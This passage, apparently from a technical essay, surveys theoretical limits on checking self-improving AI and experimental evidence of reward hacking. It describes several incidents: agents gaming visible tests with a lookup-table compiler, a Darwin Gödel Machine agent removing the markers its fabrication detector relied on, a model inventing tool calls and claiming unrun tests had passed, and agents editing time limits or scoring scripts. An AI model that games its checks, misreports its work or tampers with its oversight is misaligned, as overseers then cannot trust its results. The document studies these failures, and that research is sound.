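Their proof uses a simple score. A program earns 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise earns 0. The present agent p outputs 0, so it earns 0. The candidate q runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

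- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so V has accepted a change that was not an improvement.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so V has rejected an improvement.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can work with its own code in this way, so every gate has such a candidate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also show that a searcher can't always succeed at the easier task of finding just one improvement among the proposals when there is one, even if it can read the code that generates them.

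Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time on any candidate. Another program could run through every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists. The proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of this kind. It also doesn't show that a person would judge changes correctly.

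This is a worst-case result, and proving it takes only one problematic candidate change per gate. It does not show how often a good test suite would be wrong about the changes real agents propose.

### Checks that remain possible

A gate can avoid false approvals if it is allowed to return "don't know". For example, it could accept only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement and reject everything else. The Gödel machine works this way. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. That may be a reasonable trade-off for an owner whose present system is acceptable.

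Designers can also restrict the changes. Suppose the warehouse program may alter only three settings, each a whole number from 1 to 10. That gives 1,000 possible versions, and the owner could run every one through a fixed set of simulated weeks. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a checker that must handle every possible program.

Another option is to limit the evaluation. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can find an improvement whenever there is one if it considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for at most T steps. The self-referring candidate no longer causes trouble, because it would need more than T steps to run the whole gate inside itself, so it times out and scores 0.

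But this guarantee applies only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved quickly | Tasks solved slowly | Tasks failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
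| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. The gate makes no mistakes about the time-limited score, and no program tries to deceive it, yet the final version solves half as many tasks as the first. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss, but leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the tests' timing.

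### How small error rates add up

Most practical gates, such as test suites and human reviewers, let some unsafe changes through. Suppose a gate accepts 1% of unsafe proposals, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it rejects all of 100 unsafe proposals is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. After 500 unsafe proposals, that chance is over 99%. To keep it to 1% over 100 unsafe proposals, the gate could accept only about one in 10,000.

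An error rate that is tolerable for twelve changes a year may therefore be far too high for thousands of changes a night. An owner also cannot assume that the rate is as low as 1%, because researchers have to measure how often auditors miss harmful changes.

A stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this trade-off. At step n, δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) is the probability that it accepts a proposal if it is safe. Scrivens asks whether a gate can satisfy two conditions over an endless run:

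Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition bounds the total risk and leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. The second means the gate never stops accepting safe changes, and Scrivens counts every safe change as useful.

The two rates are linked by

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where β lies between 0 and 1 and C depends on how different safe and unsafe proposals look to the gate. As δₙ shrinks towards zero, TPRₙ has to shrink too.

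For example, suppose the gate measures each proposal, and the measurements of safe and unsafe proposals form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1. The inequality then holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3. If the designer sets δₙ = 1/n², TPRₙ can be at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these limits add up to about 10. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept at most about ten on average, however long the system ran.

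Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p > 1. If δₙ falls more slowly, for instance as 1/(n ln² n), a gate could in principle satisfy both.

For a run of fixed length, Scrivens gives an exact ceiling on the number of safe changes accepted. With N steps, a total risk budget B and separation Δ, it is

U* = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a million steps, a risk budget of 1 and a separation of 1, each step may have a false acceptance rate of 10⁻⁶. Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) is −4.753, and adding 1 gives −3.753. About 0.0000872 of the curve lies below that point, so the ceiling is about 87 accepted improvements. It is about 9 for 100 steps and about 33 for 10,000.

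A risk budget of 1 can still allow a high risk of accepting an unsafe change. If every proposal were unsafe, one would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be 63%, as in the earlier example of 100 proposals. Cutting the budget to 0.01 would reduce that chance to about 1%, but would also lower the ceiling on accepted improvements from 87 to about 2.

These numbers depend heavily on the separation. With a risk budget of 1 and a million steps, the ceiling is less than 2 at a separation of 0.09, about 40,000 at 3, and about 600,000 at 5. Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical systems, but these don't show how different safe and unsafe code changes would look to a competent reviewer.

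The work is a single-author preprint, and it assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap in whatever the gate measures. The main theorem also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay fixed, but a self-modifying system may well start to propose different kinds of changes. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing distributions under stricter conditions. The preprint says the fixed-length ceiling does not require fixed distributions, although the formula uses the same separation at every step.

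### Sound verification as a way out

Scrivens proposes accepting only changes that a sound method can verify. The simplest version starts from a system already shown to be safe with some margin. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 2 metres from every obstacle on a set of test routes, and each unit of change in the controller's parameters moves the robot's path by at most 4 metres. Changing the parameters by less than half a unit then moves the path by less than 2 metres, so the robot can't hit anything on those routes.

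In general, if the margin is m and behaviour changes by at most L per unit of parameter change, the gate accepts every version within a radius of r = m/L. L is called a Lipschitz constant. If L is correct, the gate never accepts an unsafe version, at least in the situations the original check covered.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The test changed only 147,456 parameters added to the model, not its original weights. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 changes inside the chosen radius were safe, as were 92 of 100 changes outside it. Because the gate accepts only changes inside the radius, it accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35%. That percentage depends on how many changes Scrivens sampled inside and outside the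 radius.

The absence of false acceptances is limited evidence of safety. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random probes and multiplied the result by five as a precaution, but did not prove that behaviour could never change faster than that. Fifty successes without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The test was also easy, because Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53 when the margin and the estimate of L would have allowed about 97, and perplexity inside the capped radius rose by only about 0.05. Scrivens proves bounds for systems with up to 17,408 parameters, but describes computing them for large language models as an open engineering problem.

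A model could pass this check and be unsafe in other ways, since a model that predicts text well can still write insecure code. The gate can accept changes forever, as Scrivens's second condition requires, but all the accepted versions lie within the same small distance of the original. Someone would have to verify a new starting point before the system could move further.

The method is not bound by the inequality because it inspects the full set of parameters and finds a region that contains only safe versions. A classifier that recognised the same region would not be bound by the inequality either.

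### Changes that raise performance and damage learning

A change can pass a check on current evidence and still leave the system less able to learn from new evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. Their agent makes a change only after proving that the change raises utility immediately. This is a much weaker requirement than the Gödel machine's, whose proof must account for all future reward.

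They illustrate the problem with an agent that sorts examples into two groups using a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. In the warehouse, such an agent might use the morning's order count to predict whether the day will run late. With degree 1, it can set only one cutoff between on-time days and late ones. Each extra degree lets the prediction switch once more between "late" and "on time" as the order count rises.

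After ten days with different order counts, a polynomial of degree 9 can match any pattern of late and punctual days, even one decided by coin tosses, so a perfect fit to the past would give no assurance about the eleventh day. Each increase in degree may have improved the fit, and the program could have proved each improvement.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. Learning is reliable here if, with enough examples, the agent very probably comes close to the best rule available to it, whatever process generates the data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that reliable learning remains possible if and only if the combined set of rules the agent could reach through its own changes has a fixed limit on its VC dimension. Checking each version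 separately is not enough, because many simple families can combine into a very flexible one.

Learning can still succeed without this guarantee. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they still predict well on ordinary data. The paper's most destructive result, in which the agent adds capacity without limit, also assumes a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity. But Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that any agent free to add capacity could lose the guarantee even without such a reward.

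*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, extends the argument to safety training. People correct a model with a limited number of examples and expect the corrections to carry over to new cases. If the model has become flexible enough to fit those examples without changing its behaviour elsewhere, the feedback stops working. The model could then become as hard to correct as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, even if it had no incentive to resist.

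Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose two gates. The first sets a cap, K, on the flexibility of everything the agent can reach. The second requires each new version to beat the old one on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the improvement the designer wants and ε allows for luck. Apart from a constant factor, ε is the square root of (K + ln(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the allowance is too small. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, ε is about 0.04 if K is 10 but about 0.32 if K is 1,000, so a more flexible system has to show a much larger gain to be accepted.

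With high probability, every change that passes both gates lowers the true error rate by at least τ, so the system can accept only a limited number of changes. If its error rate starts at 30% and can fall no lower than 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten. Scrivens's demand for endless accepted changes makes little sense for such a system, since it soon runs out of improvements of that size.

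The guarantee assumes that the designer sets the cap and the margins before looking at the validation data, and that the agent can't weaken the gates. An agent that can edit the gates may gain utility by doing so, and a further gate to protect them would itself need protection. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say they have not fully solved this regress. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to a gate to preserve the cap.

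## Search experiments: what more computing power does to an imperfect score

Even a gate that the system cannot edit has to compare versions by an imperfect score. More computing power lets the system search harder for changes that raise that score. If simulating a week in the warehouse takes one minute, one machine can test 1,440 versions of the scheduler a day, and a thousand machines can test 1.44 million. The owner could also run many copies of the program, as some AI developers already do with fleets of agents. Either way, the system chooses its next version from a larger pool, but whether it chooses a better one depends on the errors in the score.

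### Keeping the best of n candidates

In the simplest kind of search, the system generates n candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

S = V + E,

where S is a candidate's score, V is its true value and E is the error. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. Variances add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
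2. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. For 10,000 draws the figure is 3.85.
3. The winner's score is therefore about 3.5 above average when n is 100 and about 5.4 when n is 10,000.
4. True value and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. The true gain is about 1.8 when n is 100 and about 2.7 when n is 10,000.

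*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that true value supplies a share of the gain in score equal to Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), where V is the true value and E is the error. If true values had a standard deviation of 1 and errors had a standard deviation of 3, that share would be one tenth. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates would then score about 7.9 above average, but its true value would be only about 0.8 above average.

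With equal variances, the gap between score and true value widens from 1.8 to 2.7 as the search grows, but the true value still rises. An owner who believed the scores would expect too much but would still be right to search more. The returns diminish quickly, though, and doubling the true gain from 1.8 to about 3.5 would take roughly two million candidates instead of 100.

This calculation measures gains relative to the average candidate, but most changes to a working program probably make it worse. Suppose the average change lowers the scheduler's true value by 3, and the owner knows the present version's value exactly. The highest-scoring of 100 changed versions would score about 0.5 above the present one, so the acceptance rule would keep it, but its true value would be about 1.2 lower. With a million candidates, the highest-scoring version's true value would be about 0.4 above the present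 version's, so a larger search would correct the mistake.

Testing the winner again can also help, but only if luck inflated its score. A scheduler first tested on a quiet simulated week will probably score worse in a new one, but one that benefits from a flaw in the score itself, by printing all its labels at eight in the morning, will score just as well the second time.

### When rare errors are very large

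A larger search helps in this example because extreme values are so rare on a bell curve. The most likely way to reach a score of 6 is a true value of 3 and an error of 3. This combination is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 6, so a very high score is good evidence of a high true value.

Some errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A very high score is then more likely to come from one enormous error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a system accepts only candidates that score above a threshold, and the threshold keeps rising, the average true value of the accepted candidates can fall back to the average of all candidates. They assume that true value and error are independent, that the errors have a slightly stronger form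 of heavy tail, and that the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates rises without limit.

The table compares the bell-curve errors above with heavy-tailed errors that exceed x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. True values follow the same bell curve in both cases. The heavy-tailed figures are approximate.

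| Candidates tried | Score gain, bell-curve errors | True gain, bell-curve errors | Score gain, heavy-tailed errors | True gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 16 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 175 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,770 | 0.003 |

With these heavy-tailed errors, one candidate in 100 has an error above 10 and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. A larger search finds larger errors, and the candidate with the highest score is almost always the one with the largest error. Its true value is close to average, so the owner would have done better with the smaller search.

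Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a model for moving away from its starting version. They measure this distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards have heavy tails. If an output earns a reward of a million, producing it just once in 100,000 attempts raises the model's average reward by 10, and this small change in behaviour barely affects the KL divergence.

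Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers by predicting what people would prefer. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found no extreme scores of the kind the theorem requires. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, though Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors in practice are independent of true value. Strictly speaking, a score with a fixed maximum cannot have heavy tails, so designers can rule out the theorem's worst case by capping the score, although this does not rule out an exploit that reaches the cap.

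Software bugs can produce errors of this size. In one case, researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies, varies and selects programs, to play the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked and points kept accumulating without end. The best recorded score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known about the bug.

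### The early record

The Q\*bert case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers. Similar stories go back to Lenat's EURISKO in the early 1980s.

EURISKO gave each of its concepts and rules a number called Worth. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* reports that the Worth of the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, fell from 500 to 100 as the program played. Another field, My Creator, recorded which person or rule had produced a concept. Lenat recounted that one of the first rules EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, close to the maximum. At first he could not see why. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. It got credit for other rules' work because rules could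 edit the record that determined credit.

*EURISKO* (1983) also describes a more direct attempt at self-modification. Lenat stored the program's control code in a form the program could rewrite, but he reports that its rewrites "always resulted in bugs". The H59 story is an anecdote about a single rule from the person who built the system. Outsiders may now be able to check it, since *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code has turned up in public archives.

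Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, had no score. Short programs copied themselves in a shared memory, and copying errors produced variants. Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of 45 instructions later appeared, which had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Ray published this as an experimental result, and it shows that selection can favour programs that depend on other programs' code. It isn't reward hacking, because Tierra had no objective that the parasites failed to achieve.

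In one story from Avida, a similar system, programs evolved to behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever one mutated, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the surviving programs halted on those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate at all.

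Ofria then randomised the test inputs, but this only partly solved the problem. Some programs now sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication and sometimes didn't. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster outside it. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that replicated faster than its ancestors. None of these programs could plan or understand that it was being tested. The fast programs that survived the test were those that happened to replicate slowly during it.

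This too is an anecdote, though the researcher involved supplied it. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that such things happen but not how often. Another of its stories involves GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. GenProg scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. In an early case of harness tampering, one candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its rivals.

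### Optimising against a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes as a search guided by a reward model grows. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labelled the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

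One method was to keep the best of n answers. For this method, KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of KL, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and fall to about 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

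The simple model of independent bell-curve errors cannot explain the decline, because it predicts that true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in all the training examples, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Proxies with more parameters or more training data performed better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

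The gold model stood in for human labellers, so the experiment could not capture cases where a labeller's choice differs from what they really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and that the formulas may fail for systems that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the earlier formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

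A more substantial revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, the data rather than the amount of optimisation limits the gain. Their proof assumes that true values follow a bell curve and that nobody uses information about those values to choose which pairs to compare. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule fitted well, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

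If this rule holds, computing power alone soon stops helping. For best-of-n selection, KL is close to ln n − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. Under the rule, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

Gao and colleagues also calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, training a new reward model on new comparisons at each of k stages would raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to ln k. An unsupervised system could get this benefit only if a person or a reliable measurement kept supplying new information about true value.

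### Coding agents and visible tests

Automated tests usually provide a coding agent's score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far passing those tests reflects working software. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test combines them in one query.

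The measure of reward hacking is

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Across about 2,000 runs, every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results, though no model's gap reached zero. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the software. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap on any particular task.

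The clearest example came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler because it scored lower.

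Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code for each feature that failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but a gap can also arise because combining features is harder than building them. A large Δ therefore shows that the visible score is misleading, but not that the agent exploited it.

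More searching did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and in several settings it grew in the later steps. An earlier study by the same team, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, found a clearer trend. It used three models and gave each attempt 100 steps on two kinds of task:

- In KernelBench, the agent speeds up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible score is that program's speed on its own, and the real test is the speed of training a whole AI model that uses it.
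- In ALE-Bench, the agent writes a method for problems such as scheduling and packing. The visible score uses a limited set of cases, and the real test uses the full hidden set.

In 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations, the visible score rose without real gain. On KernelBench, the gap between the rates of visible and real success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. This is consistent with a search that finds most of the real improvements early and then increasingly selects changes that only raise the score. But reward hacking fell over successive versions of AIDE², an agent that rewrites its own code, so this pattern isn't inevitable.

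The 73.8% figure also includes some harmless failures. If a small program takes 1% of training time, making it twice as fast saves at most half a percent, and a slight slowdown elsewhere can cancel the gain. The study would count that as reward hacking even if the agent did exactly what the task asked.

The team also tested a remedy in which the model reviewed its own search for signs of reward hacking. The model saw the changes and scores so far, and any warning it gave was added to the instructions for later steps. The review happened at random in some runs and after every new best score in others. The table shows the share of optimisations that raised the visible score without a real gain.

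| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

On KernelBench, reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This pattern has no obvious explanation and may be partly due to chance. On ALE-Bench, which had only ten tasks, reviewing every new best score coincided with much more hacking. The reviews did not change the score or add any tests, so a misleading candidate that scored well could still win.

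Better tests change what the search selects, but their results were also mixed. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

They also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that an AI model had written under continuous human supervision. Its gap was 14.5 points, against a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task. The comparison is biased in favor of the supervised compiler, because about half of the hidden tests came from a public collection that its developers had used to build it. In most of its failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. This happened because the tests used during its development contained only valid programs.

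## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code

A program that searches for better answers or better programs usually stays the same while its candidates change. When an agent rewrites its own code, a successful candidate may write the next change, so an error in the score can affect the search itself as well as its results. Two such systems seem to give opposite evidence. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that a detector relied on, while later versions of AIDE² exploited their scores less often than earlier ones.

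### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short program that gave the model a command line and a basic file editor. Each of 80 iterations produced one new agent:

1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A higher score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, and having many working children makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
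2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. It receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the outer program discards it.
5. Otherwise it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140.
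6. The outer program adds the new agent to the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

The gate accepts any new version that still works, even if it scores below its parent. The score matters at the first step, where it affects how many descendants a version is likely to have. The search can therefore pass through poor versions on the way to good ones, and the best agent's lineage included two versions that scored below their parents.

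The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in open-source Python projects. Over about two weeks, the best success rate rose from 20% to 50%. With 200 tasks, chance could shift a score by about 7 points either way, so it cannot explain a 30-point gain. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder.

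The improvements were ordinary engineering. The agent changed its editor so it could replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and it began making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, show how selection can inflate a score. Success rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

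The language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the benchmark and the outer program that managed the archive and chose parents. No person approved individual changes, but the researchers monitored the system's performance and its edits, ran it in an isolated environment and limited how long each process could run.

### A detector that relied on editable code

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

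To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitated a tool call would tend to copy the markers too, so the detector searched the model's own text for them. Each new agent attempted three tasks, and on each it could earn up to 1 point for showing no sign of invented tool use, and then up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score, out of 2, was the average over the three tasks.

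The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers. The system ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents:

- Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logs to make invented tool calls easier to recognise, then tried several remedies, such as deleting text about calls that never happened. Zhang and colleagues judged that it had partly solved the problem without gaming the score.
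- Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its lineage. It had replaced the marked log entries with a structured record that contained no markers. The detector had nothing left to find, but the model could still invent tool calls.

This was harness tampering, but a reviewer who saw only the new lines might have approved them as routine tidying. A comment in the code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format. The edit does not show whether the model associated the markers with its score. Selection would favour the change either way, as it favoured Ofria's programs that happened to replicate slowly during a test.

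Agent 114 never altered the detector. The detector failed because its evidence came from code that the agent could edit.

Hiding the detector's code may still have helped. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code, but give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist, a program that devised and ran machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the program tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It was editing the code for its experiments rather than its own, but the weakness was similar because the limit was in a file the program could change.

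### AIDE²: grading on hidden data

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, separates the score an agent sees from the grade used to decide whether to keep its code. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe two nested loops in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits a program to improve a measured result, such as the accuracy of a model it trains. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent.

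1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far.
2. The new version works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the improvement of other agents' harnesses. Each task has a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both the model's output and the cost of running code.
3. As it works, the agent sees a public score. When the money runs out, it submits one solution for each task.
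4. The system scores the submissions on private data that the research agent never sees.
5. A fixed rule keeps the rewrite only if its average private score is the highest so far.

For an agent a and T tasks, the grade is

g(a) = (1/T) Σ rₜ(xₜ),

where xₜ is the solution the agent submits for task t and rₜ is its score on the private data. Because every version has the same budget, a version can't win simply by spending more on computing.

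Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which met the acceptance rule. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites. The final version from the main run matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks. One involved weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks used for selection.

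The private grade changed which versions survived. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so a rule based on that score could have accepted them. Some may have been rejected by chance, since Srikanth and colleagues say that grade differences of 0.004 to 0.007 are small compared with the variation between runs.

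Only the research agent could not see the private results. The outer agent saw the grades and could examine files from the evaluation. One of its rewrites changed how the private scoring worked. On one task, the scoring script failed every test case if any one failed, and the final version includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and their description supports that. But the patch could also raise a version's grade without making it better at research, and a system that can repair its own scoring may also be able to corrupt it.

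Another change is easy to mistake for a working safeguard when reading the code. The final version penalises candidate solutions whose scores are far from the median of the leading candidates, apparently to protect against lucky results. But when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on past runs, the penalty left the ranking unchanged, so it never affected which candidate won.

In the main run of AIDE², Weco's human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so no improved version wrote its own successor. Under Pu and colleagues' stricter definition, this would not count as recursive self-improvement. Srikanth and colleagues also tested an evolved version as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780, against 0.782 for the human-built agent, and they call the comparison inconclusive.

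### How strong is the evidence that reward hacking fell?

Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether selection had made the agents more prone to reward hacking. They used KernelBench tasks, which had played no part in selection, and followed SpecBench's method. They counted a kernel, a small graphics-chip program, as a reward hack if it ran more than 2% faster on its own but either crashed or lost over half of that speed-up when used to train a whole AI model.

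| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Approximate number of cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 21 |
| Best version after 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 cases to 12 is encouraging, but its true size is uncertain. If the 38 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. They may not be, because each case pairs a kernel with one of three models, and the same kernel could appear in several pairs. The final version and the human-built agent differ by only three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

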